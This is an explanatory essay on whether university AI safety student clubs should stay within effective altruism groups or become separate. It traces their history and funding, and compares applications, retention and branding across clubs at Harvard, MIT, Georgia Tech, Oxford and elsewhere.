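# Should AI Safety Student Groups Be Separate from Effective Altruism Groups?

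## EA groups, AI safety groups and how the second grew out of the first

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on it. It took shape around 2010, much of it among philosophers and students in Oxford. It first focused on which charities save the most lives for a given sum and how much people in rich countries ought to give them. By 2022, more than 80 universities had EA groups, which are student clubs that introduce EA ideas across several causes, such as global health, animal welfare and the risks from artificial intelligence.

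An AI safety group is a narrower kind of student club, devoted to reducing risks from advanced AI, with its own name and programme. Few existed before 2021. Many of the early ones began inside EA groups, and since about 2022 organisers have argued over whether the work should have stayed there.

### How AI became an EA cause

Some effective altruists moved from malaria nets to AI through cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems to decide which most deserves one's effort. They usually ask how much is at stake, how few people already work on the problem, and how much good an extra person could do.

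The stakes in AI are about as high as they can be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, and anyone who gives weight to people not yet born will count such a loss as far larger than the deaths of everybody now alive. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, one of EA's founders, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten, higher than for any other risk in the book. AI safety was also a tiny field when effective altruists took an interest in it, while companies spent heavily on capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. The weakest part of the case was always whether an extra person could do much good, since researchers disagreed about which work would help. But the field was plainly short of people, many able university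 students had not yet settled on a career, and EA groups already existed to influence that choice.

Some effective altruists don't accept the ranking, because they doubt the probabilities or care more about people and animals suffering now than about distant generations. People can also choose to work on AI safety without the philosophy, because they expect AI to endanger people alive today or because they find the technical problems interesting. The Harvard students who set up an AI safety group in 2022 saw room for these different motives as one advantage of a club focused only on AI.

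### A term in each kind of club

Both kinds of club bring people in mainly through an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly small-group discussions of set readings. In an EA group, the readings cover how much charities differ in what they achieve, whether animals matter morally, what we owe to future generations, pandemics, and AI. By 2022 about 50 university groups had started with a course of this kind. EA groups also hold talks, dinners, retreats and one-to-one conversations, encourage members to go to EA conferences, and help them think about careers and giving. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups worldwide, offers organisers grants and a mentoring programme that took applications for spring 2026.

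An AI safety group keeps the weekly discussions of an EA group but changes the readings. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer course of the student group MIT AI Alignment, lasts eight weeks. It first covers how fast AI is improving, then alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually intend. Designers may specify a goal that misses what they meant, or the system may learn a different goal in training. Later weeks cover the ways AI could do great harm (power-seeking systems, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare), methods for supervising a system one does not trust, techniques for interpreting its internal workings, and law and policy, including export controls and liability. The last week covers research and careers. The listed topics do not include global health, animal welfare, or whether AI deserves a student's effort more than those causes do.

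After the fellowship, the activities become more technical. In its first term, the Harvard group met over dinner on Monday evenings, and members spent about half of each two-hour meeting silently reading research papers before discussing them. By March 2023, the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 more students in its fellowship, according to The Harvard Crimson. Members had worked on new ways to detect anomalous behaviour by AI systems and on locating the components responsible for particular behaviours.

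*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports that the club took more than 150 people into its technical and policy fellowships that year, held eight speaker events, ran a reading group for graduate students that drew about eight people a session, and organised trips to Washington and to a research conference in Berkeley. More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time roles. Other results were weaker. Technical cohorts shrank by about half, organisers expected only two of six research projects to produce something publishable, and only two of some 40 people who joined groups for rapid technical training still work with the club. The club's part in the placements is also hard to judge, because almost everyone likely to stay in the field had shown an interest in AI safety early on, and some of them would presumably have entered the field without the club.

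That club is large and established. Georgia Tech says it was founded in 2022 and that more than 70 students take part in the fellowship each semester. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, had a more modest start to the year. In August 2026 it advertised two introductory fellowships, one in AI safety and one in AI policy, and an interest meeting with free dinner.

An EA group can do most of this too. The AI safety activities it runs under the EA name are its AI track. If the track later becomes a separate club, that club is a spin-off.

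### The course from Cambridge

AI safety groups built their fellowships on a curriculum that came out of an EA group. In late 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers lacked the background and drifted away, while people who knew the subject learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked on governance at OpenAI, offered to put together a structured course, and EA Cambridge organised it. They called it AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking.

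The first round was a rehearsal that ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups took the course so that they could teach it, in two cohorts, one led by Ngo and the other by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. For the second round, held online that summer, the organisers expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They accepted 168 people, and 28 facilitators led them through seven weeks of reading and 90-minute discussions, with an optional project at the end. About 120 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions.

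The 83 participants who filled in the form put their likelihood of a career in AI safety 10% higher, on average, than before the course. They gave both the earlier and the later figure at the end, from memory, because the organisers thought applicants might overstate their commitment in order to get in. The result is still rough, and it covers only half of the class, who were perhaps the keenest.

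The organisers, who came out of EA themselves, modelled the seminar on the EA fellowship, so a group that already knew how to run the fellowship could run the seminar with a new reading list. In the spring of 2022, nine university groups taught the alignment course, including groups at Oxford, Stanford, MIT and Georgia Tech, where the EA group ran it. A resource page from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) offered groups both the alignment curriculum and a companion curriculum on AI governance.

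The course then became independent of its parent group. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact, which now runs the courses, grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021, was founded in 2022, and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. Most students who take an introductory AI safety course today therefore need no contact with an EA group.

### Counting the groups

In mid-2022 an organiser listed 16 university groups with significant AI safety activities, such as a course based on the Cambridge model. All but three were EA groups, or an EA group paired with an AI safety club at the same university. By November the same organiser estimated that there were about 30. In 2024 organisers from 13 AI safety groups jointly estimated that there were about 70 such groups worldwide. They wrote that many of these had spun out of EA groups but had recently become more independent.

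Nobody appears to have published a worldwide total since then. The closest figures come from Kairos, a nonprofit that has supported AI safety groups since 2024. Its Pathfinder programme, which gives student organisers money and mentoring, has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). Kairos also reports that the programme had 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. These figures cover only the groups Kairos supports, and they would rise with its budget even if students founded no new groups. In the United States, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in July 2026 (*Help us launch AI safety university groups*).

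These counts do not measure quite the same thing. The 2022 list included EA groups with an AI track, such as the one at New York University. In 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative wants to find a founder at New York University, among other places, because it believes no group exists there. Either the track has ended or a track no longer counts as a group. Some of the growth since 2022 may therefore be old activity under a new name, but relabelling alone cannot explain a rise from 16 groups to about 70 in two years, since only 16 groups had such activity to relabel.

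Funders also treat the two kinds of group separately. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of both. It handed its support for EA groups to CEA and then, in July 2025, its support for most AI safety groups to Kairos. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes Kairos' programme for AI safety and AI policy groups; EA groups have to go to CEA. Pathfinder is still partly descended from CEA's work, because it absorbed an earlier mentoring programme that had spun off from CEA's Groups Team before Kairos took it over.

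Meanwhile, more people have been coming to AI safety without going through EA. Kairos also runs SPAR, a research programme that pairs beginners with mentors, and applications to it rose from 2,400 to 6,000 within six months in 2026. Kairos notes that many applicants traced their interest to recent events in AI, and that more of the applications were weak. In 2021, a student who had heard the case for AI safety had quite often heard it from an effective altruist, but this is much less likely now.

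### The question, and what can answer it

Should AI safety work at a university stay in the EA group as an AI track, or become a separate club?

Those who favour separation point out that a computer science student has no reason to guess that "effective altruism" involves computers, and that some who know the name will stay away because of it. A separate club can go deeper into technical work and welcome people who care about AI but not about EA's other causes. It may also avoid the damage to EA's reputation from the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading EA donor, and from the political attacks on the movement in 2026. The EA group may find it easier to give global health and animals enough attention once AI safety has its own club. On the other side, two clubs need two sets of organisers, and few students are willing to organise. The EA group may lose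 its most energetic members to the newer club. Students who enter through AI safety may never compare it with other problems, or may become enthusiastic about AI without worrying about its dangers and go into capabilities work. EA can also provide motivation and a community that a technical club finds hard to replace. And if the people and money behind the separate club still come from EA, the new name may mislead students.

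The evidence on all this is thin, and most of it comes from the people who run the groups, in the form of retrospectives, application and attendance counts, and polls of one another. At a workshop in August 2024, about 15 organisers answered a poll on 21 claims about how to run a group. Organisers know things that outsiders don't, but most of them are at leading universities, and their groups are the ones that survived. Those who founded a separate club also have some stake in that having been a good idea. Application counts are more reliable but hard to interpret, because a club that changes its name often changes its advertising and organisers in the same year, and public interest in AI has been rising throughout.

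No controlled comparison of the two kinds of group appears to exist. Nobody seems to have offered the same course under two names to random halves of a university mailing list, let alone followed both sets of students for a few years. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. That is a reason to care how the groups are set up, but "university group" there covers both kinds, and people already working in 2023 had mostly been students when the EA group was the only one on campus.

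## The forms the relationship takes on campus

An AI safety group can be separate from the EA group in some or all of its name, organisers, funding and events. Some clubs had their own name from the start but found their first members through EA-style outreach. Others kept the EA name for years, with a second society's logo beside it. Nobody has counted how often each arrangement fails, so the only evidence about their weak points comes from organisers' accounts and the few groups with a traceable history.

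### AI safety under the EA name

The simplest AI track an EA group can run is an email to computer science students advertising a course taught elsewhere. *AI safety university groups*, an overview from 2022, advised busy EA organisers to do this with Cambridge's online alignment course, which might take a couple of hours. In a fuller track, members of the EA group lead weekly discussions, the application form carries the EA group's name, and the organisers look to CEA for money and advice. Columbia's EA group also wrote its own, shorter curriculum.

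At the University of Warwick, the AI safety programme has stayed within the EA group. EA Warwick's *Reading Groups*, a page still online in April 2026, lists an AI safety discussion group as one of five programmes, along with an introductory EA fellowship, a course on alternative proteins, and two schemes for students who want help with a thesis or research project. The AI safety group lasts seven weeks. Participants take the first sessions together, then choose a technical or governance strand, and can develop a project at the end. EA Warwick hosts the group jointly with Warwick AI, a student society for people interested in AI generally, so a computer science student can come across it through that society.

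Warwick was already on the 2022 list of groups with significant AI safety activity, so the arrangement can last, though perhaps with a break. CEA (2023) named Warwick among the universities in its accelerator, the programme students used at the time to start EA groups, which suggests that the group there needed rebuilding.

An AI safety track run by an EA group can last only as long as the group does. It also needs one or two members who know enough about AI to lead the discussions, and when they graduate, the group can easily drop the course because it has plenty of other things to run. That may be what happened to the track at New York University, where EA NYU's *NYU EA Introductory Fellowship* now covers AI safety as one topic in a six-week course, along with global health, animal welfare and climate change.

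### A new name with shared people

Students at Harvard set up a separate club in the spring of 2022, just after spending a full semester on outreach about existential risk. They had handed out copies of *The Precipice*, run reading groups and hosted weekly dinners. They then wrote individually to people they already knew to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The only requirement for admission was to be considering a career in alignment. The founders gave the earlier outreach much of the credit for the club's success.

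Harvard's EA group also worked on AI. That spring it organised a series of talks on alignment, which organisers at Georgia Tech planned to use for weekly events, and in the summer it wanted another full-time community builder to work on AI safety. Harvard students thus had two clubs that relied on much the same network. The AI safety club grew quickly because other people had already spent months persuading its first members. A founder who starts a separately named club on a campus where nobody has done that work may attract very few.

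The club later changed its name to the AI Safety Student Team, or AISST. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, it now runs an eight-week reading group every semester and summer, and it was taking applications for spring 2026. AISST therefore no longer relies on other groups' reading groups for recruits.

This middle arrangement depends on people who belong to both clubs. They can borrow a speaker or recruit an audience from the other club's mailing list without any formal agreement. Once they graduate, the clubs have to cooperate deliberately, and many drift apart instead. Sometimes only a small link remains. The Michigan AI Safety Initiative (MAISI), for example, has its own name, website, email list and chat server, but is also listed in the directory of groups on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

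### Leaving the parent

Students at Georgia Tech started an EA group in 2021. The following spring, they ran the Cambridge alignment course under the EA name, with more than 35 participants. One organiser wrote that they were considering turning the course into a separate AI safety club before the next school year. A separate club could add general discussions and social events for people interested in AI.

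Many university organisers were then thinking of turning their whole EA groups towards AI safety, and the Georgia Tech organiser was replying to a critic who thought this a mistake. The critic argued that a student community could not last if fewer than 1% of its members would ever get jobs in its cause. Recent research openings at the AI company Anthropic and at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had drawn about a hundred applicants for each place. The critic wanted organisers to leave their groups and recruit for the field directly. The Georgia Tech organiser answered that general AI clubs do well although good AI jobs are scarce, so an AI safety club could probably do well too, at least at some universities. But the organiser also thought that an EA group should not focus entirely on AI safety or give its members the idea that they should all seek AI safety jobs, and starting a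 separate AI safety club avoided converting the EA group.

The 1% figure now looks too pessimistic, at least for a strong group. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative made more than 15 placements in 2025–26 with only 50 to 100 active members.

The organisers seem to have gone ahead quickly. Georgia Tech dates the AI Safety Initiative to 2022 and names Gaurav Sett as its founder. By 2026 a ten-member student board ran the club with advice from a small group of professors, and the university had published a long article about it that did not mention effective altruism. Its support increasingly came from within the university. During 2025–26 the organisers met individually with about eight professors who were new to the club, obtained free use of a conference room, and got verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to a research centre for AI safety. The dean of computing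 told them to go ahead with the centre. Nobody can tell how much of this support an EA group's AI track would have won, but a college of computing seems unlikely to plan a research centre with a club that also campaigns for causes such as malaria prevention.

The club was independent of the EA group, but some of its funding was not. Yixiong and Parv (2025) thanked Open Philanthropy for its support in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*.

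An independent club has to develop its own future organisers. Yixiong and Parv estimated that more than 90% of the club's organisers and engaged members had come through its introductory fellowship, while fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members. If the fellowship has a bad year, the club will be short of organisers a year or two later. Yixiong and Parv urged other groups to write handover documents covering routine jobs and contacts, because a club may well do more good after its founders leave than before. The club has since added a two-week trial for new organisers and pairs each one with an experienced colleague. EA groups also lose organisers to graduation, but if an AI track within one loses its leader, the parent group might revive it.

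In January 2022, Oxford students instead founded their technical AI safety group as part of OxAI, a student society for artificial intelligence. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, published that September, the founders listed this choice first among their lessons and judged that it had worked well. It gave them an audience that already cared about AI, and they found it surprisingly easy to interest these people in safety without appealing to EA. They ran the Cambridge course and held speaker events, followed by friendly socials that seemed to account for much of the benefit. They also ran student research projects that each week took only about an hour of an expert's time, which matters in a field with few mentors.

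The founders also thought that one drawback was less diversity of thought in their audience, because people who come to an event out of interest in AI have a lot in common. They later added a note to this early assessment of the launch, saying that they no longer endorsed everything they had written and had changed their objectives.

In a list of promising new clubs that spring, the Georgia Tech organiser, who was in the EA network, described the Oxford group as one that EA Oxford had started. Students who came to the talks encountered it as an AI society. Both descriptions may have been fair, since a club's advertised affiliation can differ from its founders'.

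In the summer of 2024 the group, then OxAI's safety and governance team, also left OxAI and became the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). The team thought Oxford would benefit from an organisation devoted to AI safety research and education. EA's reputation can hardly explain why the team left an AI society. A large group with its own technical and governance programmes may want to run itself, whatever its parent organisation.

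### Starting without an EA group

A student can also found an AI safety group without the involvement of an EA group. Joseph Kostousov, a second-year economics student, started the Toronto AI Safety Initiative at the beginning of the 2025–26 academic year. According to the University of Toronto, Kostousov was motivated by alarm at autonomous weapons and at experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Toronto may well have an EA club too, but Kostousov had already learned about the risk in the last year of high school.

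Founders in this position need somebody else to vouch for them. At the University of Buenos Aires, the students who started an AI safety group found a faculty member who sent emails on their behalf and came to most of the sessions. The students also presented a paper at an existing AI research discussion club and handed out flyers in AI classes with moderate success. The professor and the AI club gave the group access to a mailing list and some credibility, roughly as an EA group had done for the first spin-offs.

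The usual danger is that one person does all the work. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which began work in 2026, says that two things discourage potential founders. They would become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, and organising would take hours when they are busy with other ambitious plans. The initiative's staff search professional networks and online forums for likely founders, interview them for 20 minutes, and help those who seem suitable to find co-founders, build a website and apply for longer-term support. They also offer to do some of the organising for the most promising groups.

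EA groups have no part in this plan, although students may still hear about it through EA's wider network. The initiative's staff list attending an EA Global conference as one way a student without a local group might learn that support exists.

### Who supports the groups

CEA began supporting AI safety groups because nobody else was doing it. In 2023, its staff accepted a few into the Organizer Support Program (OSP), a mentoring scheme designed for EA organisers. For two semesters, they paired invited AI safety organisers with experienced mentors and brought AI safety and EA organisers together at retreats.

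The scheme worked fairly well, but its staff soon concluded that the work belonged elsewhere. CEA hired Agustín Covarrubias to build something more specialised. Covarrubias (2023) noted in a planning document, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, that OSP still had a public identity centred on EA groups. AI safety groups needed technical training, different ways of explaining themselves, and advice that kept up with a fast-moving field. A separate name would also help to attract organisers from outside EA's networks. Covarrubias was unsure how much this mattered, because it depended on how high the standard for new organisers was, and the people who already met it might mostly be in EA.

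In April 2024 CEA, which supports EA groups, publicly argued for separation, at least between the organisations that support each kind of group, while looking for a second founder for the new project. Its staff wrote that AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups, that some of the methods had not transferred well, and that AI safety groups "are not inherently linked to EA". The next month, CEA opened the Fieldbuilder Support Program, a sister programme to OSP for AI safety organisers. Kairos launched in October and took over the programme, which became Pathfinder in 2025.

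In 2026, CEA's Organizer Support Program (OSP) and Pathfinder offer similar support to different groups. OSP's autumn round is for university, city and national EA groups. Organisers get at least three hour-long meetings with a mentor, optional workshops and, if they are new, a ready-made plan for the first semester, but no stipend. CEA expects applicants to have already spent about 20 hours on EA ideas and to be planning an introductory fellowship, and it screens them for their knowledge of EA. It suggests that Pathfinder may suit university AI safety groups better.

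Pathfinder also gives organisers a mentor who has run a group. Kairos adds workshops, a shared chat space, a library of articles on running an AI safety group, and money for expenses, with stipends open to some graduate students. Experienced organisers who do not want a mentor can ask for the money alone. The application for autumn 2026 takes about an hour and includes recording answers to two questions. Kairos is also growing much faster than a student club could. It had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced its new funding later that year. It is hiring a team to support groups and plans to pay for regional organisers who each look after several clubs, and for residencies in which organisers learn from other groups.

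This division makes it awkward to run an AI track within an EA group, because the group has to rely on CEA, whose mentoring is built around the EA fellowship. An organiser who wants mentors, materials and a budget meant for AI safety has a good reason to found a separate club, even on a campus where the EA name puts nobody off. This probably explains some of the movement towards separate clubs since 2024.

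### What organisers thought of keeping ties

The most direct evidence of what AI safety organisers think about the EA groups on their campuses comes from the 2024 exercise. Organisers from 13 groups took part at some stage. In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online and considered writing a guide together. They decided against it because people who draft together tend to adopt one another's opinions. Instead, they asked organisers at 11 universities to write separate accounts of about two pages each, covering their aims, structure, advertising and dealings with other clubs. They received seven, and used them to draw up the claims for the poll at the August workshop. The participants also voted on which claims to discuss, and discussed eight.

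The only one of the 21 claims to mention EA was that an AI safety group with socials or coworking sessions could reasonably co-host them with the university's EA club. Three and a half participants agreed and nine disagreed, with the half presumably representing someone who was undecided. Seven wanted to discuss it.

The organisers' reluctance to cooperate was specific to EA, even though many of their groups had come out of EA groups and some still shared organisers with one. Everyone agreed that an AI safety group should work with the university's AI club, for example by proposing a safety paper for its reading group. Eight agreed that it should try to work with an AI ethics club, with only half a vote against.

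The vote is limited evidence. About a dozen people expressed a view, all of them at a workshop for AI safety organisers. Someone content to run an AI track under the EA name was much less likely to attend. The claim put to the vote covered only socials and coworking, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of sharing money, speakers or organisers.

The guide from the exercise included a stronger claim, that AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from EA groups. The organisers who wrote it labelled the claim "Uncertain", the lowest of their three confidence grades.

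One argument for distance was that students curious about AI might avoid a club that seemed to belong to EA, and effective altruists with other priorities might avoid one that seemed to be all about AI. Some organisers also worried that EA's reputation would affect the AI safety group's. In favour of closer ties, organisers thought that EA motivated people and that the two clubs could help each other in practical ways, especially where the same people ran both. This practical help is greatest just after a spin-off, when the clubs still have people in common, but that is also when outsiders are most likely to confuse them.

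One suggestion was to hold occasional joint events but no regular ones, so that each club could develop its own community. A single joint talk lets interested people find the other club, but a shared social every week would soon merge the two communities. The poll did not distinguish between occasional and regular co-hosting, so some of the nine who voted against it might have been happy with a joint dinner once a term.

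## Who applies under each name

The main argument for a separate club is that machine learning students will apply for an AI safety course but ignore an effective altruism stall. The published figures do suggest that AI safety courses draw far more of these students. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the name, or how valuable the extra applicants are.

### Five applications to one

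Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford's EA group before helping to set up MIT's AI safety club. Jeyapragasan's *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023; "CB" means community building) contains the only direct comparison of the two kinds of group on one campus. Over the previous year, MIT's AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes, with similar levels of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students who had excelled in international science competitions or already had serious research experience took part in the AI safety programmes, while very few such students took part in the EA ones.

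Jeyapragasan thought Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen a similar pattern, with slightly smaller ratios. A reader at Carnegie Mellon said AI safety had drawn a lot of interest there too, and that few people attended both clubs' events.

The fivefold figure is one organiser's rounded estimate, given without the underlying counts. It also compares a course on AI safety with an EA fellowship that covers AI as one topic among several. The ratio therefore doesn't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the subject, and MIT students might well have preferred a course on AI whatever its organisers called themselves.

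The AI safety side of the comparison is better documented. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published late in 2022, the two clubs' joint introductory fellowship attracted more than 230 applicants that autumn. About 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the update. Three months earlier, the whole enterprise had been about 15 students reading papers together once a week. These counts combine two campuses, so they can't be used to work out the number of EA applicants at MIT.

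At Oxford, where the AI safety group belonged to a student AI society, 65 people signed up for the alignment course in 2022. Of these, 57% had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), so advertising to people interested in AI also attracted many from other fields. Nine speaker events drew between 24 and 73 people each, on average 69% from STEM. The founders wrote in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* that outreach aimed at people interested in AI had reached a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach aimed at people interested in EA or in longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, but they gave no figure for the earlier audience. At least two of the people who came to their events that spring had never encountered AI safety or EA before, and by summer they had places on a selective machine learning bootcamp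 at Redwood Research.

### Later figures, including some from EA groups

Application counts from 2024 onwards are more detailed. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published its 2025–26 numbers by term, track and level of study. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe the first year of a club they founded at the University of British Columbia in 2024. Joris P, who ran CEA's university groups team, reported applications to EA groups' introductory fellowships at ten leading universities, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge.

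| Introductory course | Applied | Accepted or enrolled | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, AI safety, autumn 2022 | over 230 | about 130 | about 60 |
| British Columbia, AI safety, autumn 2024 | 58 | 32 | a high share, by the founders' account |
| British Columbia, AI safety, early 2025 | 26 | two groups | a high share, by the founders' account |
| Georgia Tech, technical AI safety, autumn 2025 | 150 | about 58 | about half |
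| Georgia Tech, technical AI safety, spring 2026 | 88 | 68 | about half |
| Georgia Tech, AI policy, autumn 2025 | 94 | about 22 | about 85% |
| Georgia Tech, AI policy, spring 2026 | 27 | 21 | about 85% |
| EA groups at ten universities, average per group, autumn 2024 | 32 | no figure | about 11 in all of 2024 |

Georgia Tech gives one rough retention figure per track for the whole year. The EA groups' figure for people who stayed is CEA's count of 113 introductory fellowship graduates across these groups in 2024.

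An AI safety club at a big technical university can draw several times as many applicants as an EA group at a famous one. Georgia Tech's club received 244 applications in autumn 2025, more than seven times the EA average a year earlier. British Columbia's received 58, less than twice that average, although the university has over 60,000 students. Neither comparison is a fair test, because the universities and years differ. Georgia Tech's total also includes 67 non-students, whom an ordinary campus EA group would have no reason to attract.

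The number of applications also depends on the time of year. At both British Columbia and Georgia Tech, applications roughly halved between the autumn and the following term, and Lucy and Josh had heard from other clubs that this is normal. Comparing one club's autumn with another's spring could therefore show a twofold gap unrelated to their names.

Applications to the EA groups changed just as much, from an average of 14 per group in autumn 2023 to 32 a year later. The groups kept the same name, but CEA had started mentoring their organisers in July instead of late August and had brought them together for a planning retreat before term. Two of the groups had received no applications in 2023. Joris P cautioned that the baseline data were incomplete, and 2023 was a poor year for EA for reasons a later section covers. Even so, if good preparation can more than double applications without a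 name change, part of any gap between an energetic AI safety club and a tired EA group must come from the difference in energy.

At Georgia Tech, applications to the technical fellowship rose without a change of name. Yixiong and Parv reported just over 160 in 2024–25, and there were 238 the following year.

AI safety clubs seem to reach graduate students, who are closer to being able to do research. In 2025–26, master's and doctoral students made up 89 of the 206 students who applied to Georgia Tech's technical track. Jeyapragasan also saw graduate students and professors take more interest in AI safety groups than in EA groups, and attributed this to the safety groups' focus on the subject itself. But organisers who pooled their experience in *AI Safety University Organizing* in 2024 agreed, with high confidence, that graduate students were hard to attract, especially for clubs that had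 none. Their best suggestion was to offer graduate students a role, such as leading a reading group.

### Put off by the name, or not informed by it

A student who ignores an EA group's AI course may dislike EA, or may not know that the group has anything to do with AI. If students don't know what the group offers, it can put "AI" in large letters on the poster and otherwise stay as it is. If they dislike EA, only real separation will help, and a new name may not be enough once they learn who runs the club.

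Most of the evidence from 2022 suggests that few students knew enough about effective altruism (EA) to dislike it. In a survey of 938 students at New York University that year, only 7.4% could explain what EA was, and 82% clearly could not. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports that most members of the US public who claimed in April 2022 to have heard of it failed a lenient check of whether they had. The ideas did not seem to repel technical students either. After the New York students read a short introduction to EA, their agreement with it was largely unrelated to what they studied, though arts and humanities students agreed slightly less. An engineer who had never heard of EA would most likely have guessed that it was a charity club and ignored it.

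The closest thing to a test is the course that Georgia Tech's EA group ran under its own name in spring 2022. One organiser counted 33 participants (35 or more in another account) and said that about 30 had no previous involvement with the group. About 15 planned to work in AI safety afterwards. The group advertised the course through university mailing lists, described the research it covered, including deep learning and efforts to interpret the inner workings of AI systems, and offered a free book about AI to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. Technical students did come to an EA group's course once they could tell what it was about. The organiser still thought a separate AI safety club would be easier to market, but doubted that it mattered much overall.

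This does not rule out dislike of EA. The count of participants excludes people who saw the EA name and deleted the email, and the course took place before the collapse of FTX, when the name was less widely known and had fewer negative associations.

In *Branding AI Safety Groups* (2024), Agustín Covarrubias of CEA described a case with the opposite result. A large EA group in a city set up an AI safety subgroup and advertised a technical fellowship to outsiders, but only a few people applied, all of them already in the EA group. Covarrubias concluded that "the issue doesn't seem to be that EA is involved"; nothing in the advertising appealed to a technical audience. Covarrubias advised organisers in this position to think harder about what their audience cared about, and not to hide the EA connection.

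The city group is one of five cautionary tales that Covarrubias loosely based on real experiences, so it shows how such a failure can happen, not how often. Some of the other tales would also count against an independent AI safety club. In one, a law student finds a policy fellowship but rules it out because the club looks like any other computer science society and runs the course on a chat server. In another, a machine learning professor who is curious about safety research assumes a student club is an advocacy group and never gets in touch. These losses are easy to miss because people who rule themselves out seldom explain why.

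Covarrubias sorted clubs' presentation into four styles. The technical style uses dark colours and fonts that look like computer code. It attracts programmers and puts off almost everyone else, and even among computer scientists it often appeals more to men than to women or non-binary people. The institutional style is sober and pale, and displays credentials and well-known partners. It works better for clubs that want law and policy students, but it does little to motivate anyone to act and can bore technical students. The impact style is warm and friendly and focuses on the problem to be solved. It can lose people who don't yet believe that AI is a serious problem, and its openness may make the club look less technically able. The fourth style aims for broad appeal with a professional look and a strong message, but is a little too vague for every audience.

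That vagueness caused problems for an organiser who ran Oxford's group for a year. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* describes how the organiser tried to welcome philosophers, economists, social scientists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists all at once, and did a mediocre job for many audiences instead of an excellent job for one.

Covarrubias noted that AI safety fellowships run by EA groups often use the impact style. The jump in applications Covarrubias saw at rebranded clubs may therefore have come from a new style as much as from a new name. An EA group could adopt the technical style without changing its name, as Georgia Tech's more or less did in 2022.

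When a reader asked whether any data supported the guide, Covarrubias answered that most of it rested on organisers' anecdotes, marketing knowledge and personal experience, and hoped that clubs would try controlled comparisons of their advertising. A trial on a split mailing list would be cheap, and it could separate the two explanations if two groups of students received the same advertisement with different signatures. Both groups would know that the course was about AI, so any gap in applications would come from reactions to the EA name. Sending a third group an advertisement for the ordinary EA fellowship would show how much the subject matters.

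An AI safety name can be misunderstood too. The founders at British Columbia defined AI safety broadly, including bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. They had hoped to excite one to three students in the first year, and about 50 people took part in their programmes. But most members cared mainly about present-day harms, and those worried about extinction were consistently outnumbered. Lucy and Josh called the result a tug-of-war, and advised founders who want to focus on catastrophic risks to start small and settle the club's priorities before expanding.

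### What else the successful clubs had

In 2022, the Harvard and MIT clubs had many advantages besides a good name. Several organisers worked nearly full time on the clubs' activities, and more than a dozen gave over ten hours a week. Harvard's club had its own office. All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the topic, and most were doctoral students. Participants got food and printed readings. The organisers wrote different messages for different audiences, advertised on the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science courses, and asked well-connected students to invite friends directly.

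Jeyapragasan compared programmes with similar levels of outreach. The number of emails and posters at MIT may well have been similar, but applicants could still have found that the programmes differed in quality. An EA group run by a few undergraduates in rooms booked at short notice would have struggled to match an introductory course taught by researchers.

How the organisers described the work probably mattered as well. They presented alignment mainly as a set of interesting technical problems that happened to be extremely important, and only secondarily as a way to do good. A founder of the AI safety club at the University of Southern California replied that students there had also preferred a syllabus with coding assignments and published machine learning papers. At Harvard and MIT, many participants liked recent research on the inner workings of AI systems best, but the course reached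 it only in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. The Harvard and MIT organisers wanted to move technical material earlier, while Georgia Tech's club planned, after 2025–26, to spend less time on technical detail and more on strategy and the reasons for caring about safety.

The Harvard and MIT clubs taught the same course in the same term, but participants at MIT dropped out at a significantly higher rate, for reasons unrelated to the clubs' names. The organisers suspected that the cause was MIT's lack of an office, a later start, fewer groups of friends taking part together, or an MIT-specific dislike of reading groups.

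Retention also varies by subject. Harvard and MIT's two AI governance fellowships began with 15 people and kept 14, while the introductory technical course kept fewer than half. Georgia Tech's policy cohorts kept about 85% and its technical cohorts about 50%. The policy courses were smaller, though, and Georgia Tech accepted fewer than one in four policy applicants in the autumn, so its policy students may have been keener.

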